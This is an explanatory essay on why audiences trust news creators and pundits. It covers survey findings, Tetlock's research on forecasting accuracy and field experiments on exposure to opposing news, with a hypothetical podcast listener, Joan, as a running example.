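Nic Newman, who wrote the report's chapter on creators, suggested in the Reuters Institute's *The true global impact of news creators* (2026) that users value creators' independence from institutions and see no hidden motives in them. He called the result for impartiality "slightly odd", since many creators plainly take sides, and thought audiences might appreciate their openness about it. People may also not notice a slant they share. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, participants judged chatbots that agreed with them to be unbiased, and a like-minded creator could seem impartial for the same reason.

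Users may also be right to trust commentators. The Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) cites an estimate by Reporters Without Borders that the Turkish government controls about 90% of the national media. The five creators whom Turkish respondents mentioned most often all criticise the government, so a viewer who trusts them more than the evening news could well be judging correctly. In France, Hugo Travers, known as HugoDécrypte, explains politics and world affairs in a fairly neutral tone and reaches 28% of people under 35.

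In the United States, the creators people mentioned most tended to be strong partisans, such as Tucker Carlson on the right and Hasan Piker on the left. Newman reported very little crossover between their audiences and said these creators talk almost exclusively to people who share their views. The exception was Joe Rogan, whose audience is so large that it includes people from both sides. The finding describes each audience's politics, not everything its members hear, so a regular Carlson viewer may also watch network news.

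About 12% of Americans in the survey got all or most of their news from creators. They were three times as likely as the general population to call creators more trustworthy than mainstream media. The 3% who got news only from creators were also more likely to place themselves on the far left or far right. The Reuters Institute suggested that relying only on creators could be reinforcing extreme views, but people with extreme views may also give up on other media sooner. The survey included about 2,000 people in each country, so that 3% was only about 60 Americans.

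### Trust in creators and journalists

Syracuse University's Center for the Creator Economy published results in October 2026 that look more favourable to creators. Kobland (2026), in *YouTube Overtakes TV as Top Source of Political News, Study Finds*, reports the center's survey of 1,001 American adults, recruited through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research. On political topics, 61% said they trusted a famous independent creator as much as a famous journalist or a big news organisation, but 79% saw a meaningful difference between a creator and a journalist. Asked whether they trusted professional journalists more, 41% agreed, 35% disagreed and 25% were neutral. The 61% is therefore close to the share of respondents who did not say they trusted journalists more.

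The claim in the title rests on a gap of 0.4 percentage points. YouTube was the most-used platform for political news for 16.5% of respondents, and television for 16.1%. In a sample of this size, chance could move either figure by about two points. People who take paid surveys online may also watch more YouTube than others. Traditional media still led in the Weidenbaum Center's *Where Americans get and trust political information*, which used an October 2025 survey.

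In the Syracuse survey, 86% said they trusted independent news creators more when those creators publicly corrected their mistakes. If listeners act on this, Joan's host has a good reason to bring up the recession he wrongly predicted. But respondents can easily approve of corrections in a survey without acting that way as listeners. In the experiments by Sah and colleagues, people who got no feedback followed confident advisers much more closely than unsure ones, and a host may guess that his audience would also follow him more closely if he sounded sure.

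### What viewing records add

People can misremember how much news they watch, or prefer not to admit it, so some researchers use records of what television sets were showing. Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Selective exposure and echo chambers in partisan television consumption*, linked viewing data to political records or survey answers in three datasets. About 15% of Americans watched more than eight hours of partisan television a month, or roughly 16 minutes a day. About a quarter of Republican primary voters watched that much Fox News, according to PoliSciData's *One in Seven Americans Watch Partisan TV Heavily*.

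More than half the audience of partisan channels consisted of weak partisans, independents and supporters of the other party. Broockman and Kalla argue that people come to a channel for qualities unrelated to politics and then watch it out of habit, without fully sharing its slant. This matters for the dispute over whether commentators change minds or only please people who already agree, because a viewer who starts watching for a presenter's manner may hear hours of opinion that she didn't already hold. Pew's respondents, who gave several reasons besides agreement for following influencers, seem to be in a similar position.

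Broockman and Kalla also found that viewers mostly watched only one partisan channel and stayed loyal to it. PsyPost notes that some of the data covered whole households and that none of it included radio, print or online news. In household data, a couple who each watch a different partisan channel look like one viewer who watches both, so people's viewing could appear less one-sided than it is.

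*Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences* reached a similar estimate using billions of viewing and browsing events from 2016 to 2019. It put the share of Americans with politically segregated news diets through television at 17%, about four times the share online. Television viewers were also several times more likely than online audiences to keep a partisan diet from one month to the next, which fits the loyalty that Broockman and Kalla found. Hosseinmardi (2022) notes that the studies that found little sign of large echo chambers on social media had left out television, a major source of news for Americans.

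Researchers in this field often call one-sided viewing an echo chamber, but by Nguyen's definition it is an epistemic bubble. People in an echo chamber have learned to distrust outside sources, and viewing records can't show whether someone distrusts the channels she doesn't watch.

### Fame and accuracy

Surveys of trust can't show whether audiences trust the right people, because that depends on how often commentators are right. The best-known attempt to measure their accuracy is Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Starting in the 1980s, Tetlock asked 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends to give probabilities for future events. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country becoming more free, becoming less free or staying about the same. The experts answered questions inside and outside their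 own specialisms. Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probabilities over almost two decades and compared them with what happened.

As a group, the experts did little or no better than someone who gave each of the three answers an equal chance. Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, were more accurate than the experts. Specialists were hardly more accurate than well-informed people from other fields, which weakens the case that Joan should just find the right kind of expert on the war abroad.

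Experts whom the media consulted more often were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. Tetlock linked this to a difference in thinking style, using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's division of thinkers into hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Hedgehogs tried to explain most events with a single theory and were very sure of themselves, while foxes drew on several theories and qualified their claims. Foxes forecast more accurately, but hedgehogs are better suited to broadcasting because their stories are clear and confident.

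The scoring rule from the forecasting tournaments, in which lower scores are better, penalizes overconfidence. Suppose Joan's host and a duller economist forecast the same events, and 70% of them happen. The economist gives each event a probability of 0.7 and scores (0.7 × 0.09) + (0.3 × 0.49) = 0.21 on average. The host gives each one 0.9 and scores (0.7 × 0.01) + (0.3 × 0.81) = 0.25. He knows which way events are likely to go, but his overconfidence leaves him with the same score as someone who answered 0.5 every time.

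Tetlock also asked experts about their mistakes. Many replied that the event they predicted had almost happened, or that they were wrong only about the timing. A podcast host can give the same explanations to an audience that likes him, with nobody present to dispute them.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had picked hard questions, and that experts would have looked much better on questions that specialists find easy and the public gets wrong. Tetlock's comparison supports Caplan to some extent, because the undergraduates who answered some of the questions did much worse than the experts. Tetlock later stressed that the experts beat chance on questions about the coming year, but that their advantage disappeared over three to five years. So his results are better evidence against experts' long-range predictions than against expertise in general.

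The study has other limits for someone in Joan's position. Tetlock promised the experts confidentiality, so nobody can look up a particular commentator in the book. The link with fame is also a correlation. Journalists may choose confident experts, or attention may make experts more confident. The experts answered a researcher's questions in private, while a host chooses which predictions to make in public and can word them too vaguely to score.

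For *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (2011), students at Hamilton College in New York State scored 472 predictions that 26 columnists, television commentators and politicians made between September 2007 and December 2008. Nine people did better than a coin toss, two did worse, and the students couldn't distinguish the other 15 from chance. With an average of only 18 predictions each, many moderately good forecasters would have ended up in that last group. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 of 18 predictions right about 5% of the time, so a commentator needs about 13 correct predictions to stand out. One whose true accuracy is 65% would get that many only about a third of the time. The period also ended with large Democratic victories, which favoured anyone inclined to predict them.

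In 2013 Jadrian Wooten and Ben Smith, economists at Washington State University, analysed sports predictions on Twitter and estimated that a professional pundit who sounded confident gained about 17% more followers, while one who got every game right gained about 3% more. Sports fans learn the result within hours, so they should find it easier than most audiences to notice who is wrong. But the estimate doesn't come from an experiment, and people can follow a pundit for entertainment without believing him.

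These studies suggest that popularity is poor evidence of accuracy, but they don't show whether Joan trusts her host too much, since an audience could know that a famous pundit is often wrong and discount what he says. To find out, a researcher would have to record how confident she is in each of his claims and then check how many were true.

### Scoring gurus by how they talk

Most commentary can't be scored like a forecast, so some researchers look for warning signs in how commentators talk. On their podcast *Decoding the Gurus*, the psychologists Christopher Kavanagh and Matthew Browne go through long extracts from a popular speaker and rate the speaker on a checklist called the Gurometer. In Clearer Thinking's *The seductiveness of secular gurus* (2026), Kavanagh defines a secular guru as someone who resembles a traditional guru but appeals to science, psychology or history instead of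 the supernatural. His warning signs include narcissism, conspiracy theories, grievances, revolutionary theories, claims to expertise in many disciplines, empty statements that sound profound, and profiteering.

Like Ballantyne, Kavanagh thinks experts stray from their fields partly because admirers ask for their opinions on everything. One of his examples is Luc Montagnier, a French virologist who did important work and later promoted homeopathic ideas about DNA, much as Linus Pauling promoted vitamin C.

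He also warns about speakers who mix well-supported findings with speculation. A listener who confirms the findings may then trust the speculation too. This is a sampling error, because the claims that are easy to check aren't a fair sample of everything the speaker says. Joan makes the same error if she checks only what the host says about official inflation figures.

Something similar happens when a guru attacks scientific institutions. Kavanagh accepts that criticism of peer review and unreliable published studies can be fair, but says it doesn't make the critic's own theory more likely to be true. He adds that the gurus he studies cite psychology's failed replications but show almost no interest in the reforms researchers have adopted in response, such as publishing their plans before collecting data.

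Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Kavanagh, suggested that the verdict depends partly on the definition. A charismatic speaker with a large audience and many odd ideas might do some good if he clearly labelled them as speculation. Kavanagh agreed that individual traits can be harmless, but saw danger when they appear together, and when a speaker offers one system to explain everything without saying how sure he is of each part.

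The traits may also fit almost any popular thinker who disagrees with the experts. The meteorologist Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that the continents move, would have scored points for a revolutionary theory, for working outside his field and for quarrelling with the establishment, yet he was right that they move. If, for example, 80% of unreliable popular thinkers and 60% of reliable ones complain that the establishment ignores them, the likelihood ratio for the complaint is 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3, so the complaint is weak evidence against a speaker.

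Kavanagh and Browne picked speakers who already seemed guru-like, so nobody can work out the real ratios from their sample. A better test would take a random sample of popular thinkers, have people rate transcripts with the names removed, and compare the ratings with each thinker's record of accuracy. Kavanagh's point about expressing confidence would probably hold up best in such a test, since it matches what Tetlock found about overconfident experts.

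### The case of Jordan Peterson

Jordan Peterson is a Canadian psychologist who became famous in 2016 through videos criticising political correctness and now also comments on religion, politics and philosophy. Some of his critics explain his authority with relevance theory, an account of communication that Sperber developed with the linguist Deirdre Wilson. Sperber's idea of the guru effect is based on this theory.

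According to the theory, listeners assume that a remark will be worth the effort of understanding it, and they look for a meaning until they find one that justifies that effort. Usually they find it almost immediately. If a student arrives late and says "I missed the bus", listeners understand at once that she failed to catch it. An obscure remark takes more effort to understand, and an admirer may take the extra effort as a sign that the remark is deep.

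Peterson's first book, *Maps of Meaning* (1999), calls meaning the "manifestation of the divine individual adaptive path", and he has since defined it in several other ways. A reader who trusts him will look for a deep idea that unites the definitions. He can answer critics by saying they have misread him, which is hard to disprove if the text can be read in several ways. Critics think admirers look for an allegory even in his plainest advice, such as to pet a cat when you meet one on the street.

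The history of Peterson's books only partly supports this explanation. *Maps of Meaning* sold very few copies when it appeared in 1999, and the audiobook became a bestseller in 2018, after he was famous. The text was just as hard to understand in 1999, so difficulty alone hadn't won him admirers. This fits Sperber's account, in which trust has to come first. But *12 Rules for Life* (2018), which sold widely, is much plainer, and the guru effect doesn't explain why people trusted Peterson to begin with. Some of the trust may be deserved, since Greenberg thought the personality lectures he had seen were a good account of the research.

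The method also depends on which passages the critic quotes. Sperber's examples of intellectual gurus included Jacques Derrida, a philosopher whom Peterson has attacked for years. If the same analysis fits both men, it may describe a real feature of obscure writing, but it can't help a reader decide which of them is right.

### What surveys cannot show about cause

People who use creators trust them more than other people do, but this gap can appear even if listening has no effect on trust. Suppose that half of 1,000 people already trust creators, and that 45% of those who trust them start to follow one, compared with 9% of those who don't. There would then be 225 followers who trusted creators beforehand and 45 who didn't. Together they make up 27% of the total, which matches the Reuters Institute's figure. Of these followers, 83% trust creators, compared with 38% of everyone else, although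 nobody has changed their mind.

The gap could also have other causes. Losing faith in politicians may lead someone both to switch from television news to creators and to believe what creators say. The Syracuse center found that trust in creators rose with the use of social media for news, but young people use social media more, and they might trust creators for reasons unrelated to how much they see of them.

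Surveying the same people twice would help establish the order of events. If Joan had answered a survey before she found the podcast, a researcher could see whether she already distrusted drug companies. Even then, an illness in the family or a news story about drug prices might have changed her views during those three years. Researchers can rule out such explanations only by choosing at random who starts following a commentator, as some field experiments have done.

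## Field experiments that changed whom people follow or watch

In some field experiments, researchers randomly assign people to start following a commentator, and in others they randomly assign people to start hearing the other side. Participants then listen and watch at home for weeks or months, which is much closer to Joan's situation than a short conversation inside a survey.

### Starting to follow new creators

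*How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. The researchers surveyed them in August 2024, before the November presidential election, and again in January 2025. For most participants, a computer model picked five creators who suited their tastes and whom they didn't already follow. The researchers encouraged these participants to follow the creators until late December.

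Each person's five creators came from one of three pools. Creators in the first pool were mostly apolitical and usually made videos about things like food, fashion or celebrities, but a non-profit programme paid them to make about ten fact-checked videos on subjects such as corporate power and the cost of health care. These videos had a progressive slant but didn't favour a party. Creators in the second pool were mostly political and commented on the news from a progressive and often partisan standpoint. Creators in the third pool avoided politics, so the people assigned to them provided a test of what extra time on social media does by itself. Of the two groups given no new creators to follow, one received short progressive messages by text and email every two weeks, and the other received nothing.

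People rarely watch a creator just because a survey recommends them. Chmel and colleagues therefore paid some participants $1 for each creator they followed, while others could earn $20 every two weeks by answering questions about the creators' recent videos. The questions avoided politics so that the quiz itself wouldn't teach people anything relevant. A recommendation alone raised viewing about 30% as much as the quizzes did, and the researchers based their main findings on the quiz groups, which had about 360 people each.

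People in the quiz groups watched 11 to 15 videos from each of their five creators. Videos typically lasted 60 to 90 seconds, so total viewing time was about one to two hours over more than four months. The table shows how far two of the groups moved, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with people who | Mostly apolitical creators | Mostly political creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political knowledge and interest, before the election | got nothing | 0.19 | 0.36 |
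| Liberal policy views, before the election | got nothing | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Liberal policy views, before the election | followed non-political creators | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Giving to liberal over conservative causes, January | got nothing | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Giving to liberal over conservative causes, January | followed non-political creators | 0.19 | 0.13 |

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile, and a shift of 0.2 to about the 58th. These changes are modest, but Chmel and colleagues judged them larger than the usual effects of campaign outreach or partisan television.

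Chance could explain both figures in the second row. The figures in the third row are larger partly because people who followed non-political creators became about 0.1 standard deviations more conservative. Chmel and colleagues suggest that these young, fairly liberal people spent more time on platforms where the political content was to the right of their own views. Following progressive creators may therefore have mostly offset a drift to the right. The difference in policy views had disappeared by January.

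The evidence on donations is firmer. Participants divided $100 among charities and campaign groups, and the researchers paid out 50 of these choices at random. In the control group, 61% gave to a liberal cause. The share was 13 percentage points higher among followers of mostly apolitical creators and 8 points higher among followers of political ones. After Chmel and colleagues corrected for 94 comparisons, the results on knowledge and donations held up best. Their findings on policy views and party preferences were weaker, and up to 30% of results like these could be false positives.

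People who followed political creators were also about six points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris than people who followed non-political ones. But the researchers found no similar difference in votes for the House or the Senate, so they treat this result with caution. None of the creators made people more likely to vote.

### Why apolitical creators may persuade more

The apolitical creators shifted policy views about as much as the political ones, although only 20% of their videos dealt with politics, compared with 77% of the political creators' videos. Chmel and colleagues concluded that the apolitical creators were probably much more persuasive per political video.

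They also found that people rated the apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy. Creators were most persuasive to the people who felt most connected to them and trusted them most, as one would expect if a parasocial relationship makes people more willing to believe someone. But the researchers couldn't assign trust at random, and people may have trusted a creator more because they were coming to share the creator's views. The comparison per video is also uncertain, because the first video on a subject may change more minds than the fiftieth.

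Someone who is good at cooking videos has no special competence on corporate power, so this result resembles what happened when Joan's host turned from inflation to medicine. Text messages on the same issues raised liberal giving by only 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for the apolitical creators, which gives a rough idea of how much the messenger matters. Some of this gap may have nothing to do with trust, because a video holds attention longer than five bullet points. The programme checked the facts in its videos, so followers may have had good reasons to change their minds. Nobody tested whether they would have believed an apolitical creator who was wrong.

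All the creators leaned left or avoided politics, so the experiment can't show whether conservative creators would have had the same influence. The researchers also picked the creators and paid people for their attention. On YouTube, people watched their assigned creators 9.5 times as much in weeks when a quiz was open. Chmel and colleagues think they may have underestimated creators' influence, because people feel closer to creators they choose themselves. But people often already agree with the creators they choose, which leaves less room for persuasion. Managers of the programme that paid the apolitical creators helped design the study but had no access to the data.

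The effects also seemed larger among people who disagreed with the progressive content. Joan might therefore be more open to an opposing view from a creator she follows for recipes than from a programme presented as the other side.

### Dropping hostile voices

In *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, Rathje and colleagues report two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 people, in which they paid participants to unfollow highly partisan influencers on Twitter, now called X. Those who unfollowed the influencers felt 23.5% more warmly towards the other party than the control group did, and the difference lasted at least six months. Because the percentage is relative, the change was probably smaller than it sounds. If the control group rated the other party at 20 out of 100, for example, a 23.5% improvement would bring the rating to about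 25.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the order of posts in people's X feeds without changing whom they followed. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, they used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy, and moved those posts up or down in 1,256 people's feeds. Seeing more or fewer of them changed people's feelings about the other party by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers detected no difference in this effect between Democrats and Republicans.

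In both studies, people's feelings changed without any challenger making a case to them. If Joan's host spends part of each episode mocking doctors, skipping the show might make her more willing to listen to a cardiologist, but it wouldn't teach her anything about the heart drug.

### The first tests of hearing the other side

Most early experiments with opposing sources used social media, because it is easy to add an account to someone's feed. In a study published in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid regular Twitter users to follow a bot for a month. The bot reposted messages from politicians, commentators, news organisations and campaign groups on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became clearly more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but chance could explain their shift.

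Many people took this result as evidence that hearing the other side backfires, but in 2021 the economist Ro'ee Levy (not the philosopher Neil Levy) reported a different one. He invited Facebook users to subscribe to either liberal or conservative news outlets, chosen at random. After two months, people who had received news from the opposing side were less hostile to the other party, but their political opinions hadn't changed. He also found that Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones, even when they had subscribed to both.

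In the same year, Andrew Guess and colleagues reported an experiment in which they paid people to make a partisan news site their browser's home page and follow it on Facebook. Visits to the site and knowledge of recent events rose briefly. They found little effect on opinions or feelings about the parties, but participants' trust in mainstream media was lower up to a year later.

In a study published in 2023, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to cut the posts that 23,377 American users saw from like-minded sources by about a third for three months around the 2020 election. These users saw more from opposing sources and less uncivil language, but they did not become measurably less hostile or extreme, or less likely to believe false claims. However, the researchers reduced like-minded posts without supplying a challenger, and most of what people see on Facebook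 has nothing to do with politics.

### Fox viewers who watched CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla exposed people to much more opposing news in an experiment they ran in 2020. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* summarises the version that the *Journal of Politics* published in 2025. Broockman and Kalla used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News, a conservative channel, and very little of CNN or MSNBC, which lean liberal. Their later work on television audiences found that partisan viewers stay loyal to one channel.

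Lempinen (2022), in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, reports that the 763 participants in Broockman and Kalla's experiment were 54 years old on average, strongly conservative, and watched about 14 hours of Fox a week in the evenings. All had said they would watch another channel for at least an hour a week if paid. Broockman and Kalla offered a randomly chosen 40% of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox from August 31 to September 25. This group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, an interview with the two researchers, reports that they checked the viewing with surprise quizzes. The viewers averaged 12.4 out of 15.

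Fox had concentrated on protests against racism, some of them violent, while CNN had concentrated on COVID-19 and how the election would be run. Three days after the payments stopped, people who had watched CNN were more likely than the others to believe things CNN had covered. They were more likely to doubt that the Trump campaign was taking serious precautions against the virus at its rallies, and less likely to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal votes. According to the Washington Examiner's *All the news that partisans want to watch*, CNN viewers were 6 percentage points more likely to say that other countries had handled COVID-19 better than the United States, and 7 points more likely to support voting by mail.

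Other views moved less. The CNN viewers rated Trump about 3 points lower on a 100-point scale, but they didn't trust Joe Biden more, and the researchers found no effect on how they voted. Their views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed. Their doubt that Fox would report something bad Trump had done rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but their opinion of CNN stayed the same.

People can learn from a source they dislike if they think it selects facts more often than it invents them. Nguyen's account of echo chambers would instead lead us to expect these viewers to dismiss CNN's reports, because they had heard Trump attack the network for years. Suppose a Fox viewer thinks there is a 30% chance that the United States has far more infections than comparable countries. He also thinks there is a 90% chance that CNN would report this if it were true, and a 30% chance if it were false.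 The likelihood ratio is 3, so hearing the report should raise his estimate to about 56%, although he still thinks CNN is biased. The people most convinced that CNN makes things up may also have turned down the offer at the start.

Broockman and Kalla found that each channel tends to leave out facts that embarrass its own side, which they call partisan coverage filtering. CNN, for example, gave less coverage than Fox to the agreements between Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which were a success for Trump. The researchers could afford to test switching in only one direction, and would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox if a Democrat had been president.

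Two months later, nearly all the viewers had gone back to their old habits and most of the changes in their opinions had faded. Once the new facts stopped coming, they again got most of their news from Fox. This is a problem for testing beliefs at intervals, because Joan's best interval of four months came from a simple model in which a corrected mistake stays corrected. If her host's weekly episodes restore the old belief within two months, a test every four months leaves her with the corrected belief only half the time. She might do better to keep a note of what the cardiologist told her and reread it when the host returns to the subject. Changes don't always fade this quickly, though. In the chatbot experiments, belief in conspiracy theories was still lower two months after a single conversation.

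### Seven months of opposing news in Türkiye

In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) tested a longer exposure in Türkiye, where the government controls much of the news. In 2021 and 2022 they recruited 4,720 people through online advertisements. In the main comparison, they assigned some opponents of the ruling party, the AKP, to a pro-government outlet and some AKP supporters to an outlet critical of the government, and left others to their usual news. For seven months, the first two groups followed their outlet on social media, received its top headlines weekly in a phone app, and could earn money from monthly quizzes.

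People moved towards the side they had been hearing. The table gives the differences from the control group at the end of the seven months.

| Outcome | Supporters who got critical news | Opponents who got pro-government news |
|---|---|---|
| Liking for the AKP (five-point scale) | −0.14 | +0.19 |
| Intention to vote for the AKP | −6 percentage points | +5 percentage points |
| Intention to vote for the opposition | no change | −6 percentage points |
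| Effects on party attitudes a year later | gone | still present |

Pro-government news had a more lasting effect than critical news. Bowles and colleagues coded about 150,000 stories and found that the pro-government outlets covered a wider range of subjects and varied more in slant, sometimes publishing stories that favoured the opposition. Opponents of the government came to see these outlets as more informative, diverse and entertaining than they had expected. The critical outlets had less money and focused on contentious issues, where people's views may be harder to change.

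In this experiment, opponents of the government heard the other side, as the usual advice recommends, and became less partisan. They also rated the government's performance 0.18 standard deviations higher, and those with weaker political loyalties became less supportive of democratic principles. Listeners may move towards a challenger whether or not the challenger is right, as people did when chatbots argued for conspiracy theories.

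After four months, people who had been getting pro-government news were slightly more negative about the AKP, which looks like the backlash that Bail and colleagues saw among Republicans. By the seventh month this had reversed. Hostility between the two camps had fallen at four months but was back to its usual level by seven. A researcher who had stopped at four months would have concluded that hearing the other side hardens opinions and reduces hostility, but neither effect lasted.

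### Why the results differ

The table puts the experiments side by side. A dash means that the findings told here don't cover the outcome.

| Experiment | Who was exposed to what | How long | Knowledge | Opinion | Hostility to the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues (2018) | Twitter users, opposing politicians and commentators | 1 month | – | Republicans moved further away; no clear change in Democrats | – |
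| Ro'ee Levy (2021) | Facebook users, opposing news outlets | 2 months | – | No change | Fell |
| Guess and colleagues (2021) | Internet users, a partisan news site | About 2 months | Rose briefly | Little change | Little change |
| Nyhan and colleagues (2023) | Facebook users, a third fewer like-minded posts | 3 months | No change in belief in false claims | No change | No change |
| Broockman and Kalla (2025) | Fox viewers, CNN | 4 weeks | Rose | Moved on subjects CNN covered, then faded | No change |
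| Bowles and colleagues (2025) | Turkish partisans, opposing news outlets | 7 months | – | Moved towards the outlet's side | Fell, then returned |
| Chmel and colleagues (2025) | Young Americans, new progressive creators | Over 4 months | Rose | Moved left by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations | – |
| Rathje and colleagues | Twitter users, fewer hyperpartisan influencers | Followed for 6 months | – | – | Fell |
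| Piccardi and colleagues (2025) | X users, more or fewer hostile posts | 10 days | – | – | Rose or fell with exposure |

The experiments disagree partly because they exposed people to different sources. The Twitter bot passed on short messages from politicians and campaigners, whom a Republican would immediately recognise as opponents. CNN and the Turkish outlets mostly supplied news, including events that people's usual sources had left out. Piccardi and colleagues showed that hostile posts make people feel colder towards the other party. Nobody has yet compared a hostile challenger with a courteous one who makes the same case over several weeks, so the effect of tone on opinions is still unknown.

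The amount of exposure matters too, but it doesn't explain the pattern on its own. Fox viewers watched about 23 hours of CNN in a month, while Chmel's participants moved a little after one or two hours of short videos. Attention probably matters more. Broockman and Kalla, Chmel and colleagues, and Bowles and colleagues all paid people for correct answers about what they had seen. Levy's participants could scroll past an opposing headline, and Facebook often didn't show it to them at all. In Chmel's experiment, people who got only a recommendation improved their recall of the creators' videos about 15% as much as people who got the quizzes. A lack of pay can't explain the 2018 backlash, though, because Bail and colleagues also paid their participants.

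The studies also measured different outcomes. Bail and colleagues asked about general political principles, such as how much the government should regulate business. People have usually held such views for years, and a month of messages contains little that is relevant to them. Broockman and Kalla also asked about events of the past few weeks. If they had asked only about policing, climate change and race, they too would have reported that opposing news hardly changes minds. Hostility and opinions did not change together either. In Levy's study only hostility fell, and in the CNN study only opinions changed.

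Some of the difference may also be due to chance. The 2018 backlash appeared clearly in only one party, and none of the later experiments in the table found a lasting one. Bowles and colleagues found little sign that hearing the other side makes people more polarised, even among strong partisans. Strong partisans changed less, but mostly because they read less of the assigned outlet. Those who read it seem to have changed about as much as everyone else.

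A few hours of attention to a good source could plausibly change Joan's mind about whether a trial of the heart drug took place and what it found. It probably wouldn't change her view on whether governments should regulate drug companies more strictly. She might also come to like cardiologists more without believing what they say, or the reverse.

### What happens when nobody is paid to listen

These experiments support the remedy only indirectly. People are usually advised to choose a strong challenger for themselves and return to one at intervals, but in all these experiments the researchers chose the sources, usually paid participants to attend to them, and kept the exposure going continuously for weeks. Most of the sources were news outlets, which report events, and few were experts who argued against a particular belief. The researchers mostly measured opinions and feelings, with a few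 questions that had right answers. The experiments show that people who attend to opposing material can learn from it and usually don't recoil, but they don't show that people who arrange this for themselves end up with more accurate beliefs.

People who would benefit from hearing challengers may also be the least likely to start. In *Breaking the Bubble*, Blattner and Rasocha (2025) studied conversations between political opponents in Brazil. They paid people well to go through with their assigned conversations, which let them measure both who avoided opponents and how contact affected hostility. The most hostile partisans were the ones who avoided opponents. In the experiment with Fox viewers, everyone had agreed in advance to watch another channel, and Chmel's typical participant was very open to following new accounts. The average effects in those two experiments may not apply to listeners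 who would refuse.

Payment sometimes starts a habit that lasts. In Türkiye, people were still reading more of the opposing news at least a year after the quizzes ended, and Chmel's young American participants kept watching their new creators after the payments stopped. The Fox viewers mostly went back to Fox. This may be because the first two groups had added a source to their usual ones, while the Fox viewers had given up evening programmes they liked. If so, Joan would be more likely to keep listening to a cardiologist's programme if she could keep listening to the host as well.

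A direct test would offer regular listeners of one commentator a schedule and a list of strong challengers, let them choose, and later test how accurately they judged claims that researchers had already fact-checked. It would have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, researchers need roughly 16 / d² people in each group, or 1,600 for an effect of 0.1. But if unpaid listeners heard only 30% as much as paid ones, as Chmel's recommendation-only groups did, and the effect shrank in proportion, an effect of 0.1 would fall to 0.03. Each group would then need about 18,000 people, nearly four times the number in the whole Turkish experiment.

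## Cases of people who put their beliefs to a test

Researchers haven't yet run a large trial of people who choose their own challengers, but a few people have publicly chosen theirs. They had more at stake than the paid volunteers in the field experiments, since their reputations and, in one case, $100,000 depended on the result.

### Two psychologists who expected to disagree

While serving in the Israeli army in the 1950s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments barely predicted performance, yet he went on feeling just as sure. He spent much of his later career showing how intuition goes wrong. Another psychologist, Gary Klein, came to admire expert intuition after studying fire commanders, who usually thought of one plan, ran through it in their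 heads and acted on it, with good results.

According to LitCharts' study guide to Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman invited Klein to work with him. They spent several years on the question of when to trust a professional's intuition. They had no judge, but both had to put their names to the same answer.

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The situation must contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions, and some can spot an infection before a blood test detects it. Long-range political forecasters fail the first because the events are too complex to predict. Kahneman and Klein also thought that most professionals are skilled at some tasks and not at others, and that neither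 they nor the people watching them can easily see where the skill ends. For example, a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell its products but not whether its shares are cheap.

By these conditions, Joan's host could have learned something about inflation but not about how a distant war will end. Medicine has reliable cues, but he has never practised it. The heart drug's benefit may not show in any single patient, so even a cardiologist's intuition would be a poor guide to it. Joan should ask the cardiologist about the trials.

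Neither Kahneman nor Klein gave up his main findings, which had never contradicted each other because they came from different kinds of work. They came to agree on most of the points where they had first disagreed. Their feelings changed less. Kahneman still enjoyed seeing overconfident experts fail, Klein still recoiled from the word "bias", and each mostly worked with colleagues who felt as he did.

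### A physicist who checked the temperature record

Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the evidence for global warming. *Richard Muller on Moving From AGW Skeptic to Believer* (2017), a blog post, quotes an interview in which he said that the United Nations climate panel had not adequately dealt with five issues. He and his daughter Elizabeth founded a non-profit, Berkeley Earth, to examine them. *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic* (Muller, 2012) describes how the team tested sceptics' objections.

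| Objection | Check |
|---|---|
| Growing cities trap heat and raise the readings | Repeat the analysis with rural stations only |
| Earlier researchers used fewer than 20% of the available stations | Use nearly all of them |
| Many stations are of poor quality | Analyse good and poor stations separately |
| People adjust the data by hand | Automate the whole analysis |

None of these problems distorted the result much. The team found that land temperatures had risen by 2.5°F in 250 years, including 1.5°F in the last 50, and Muller concluded that people had caused almost all of the warming.

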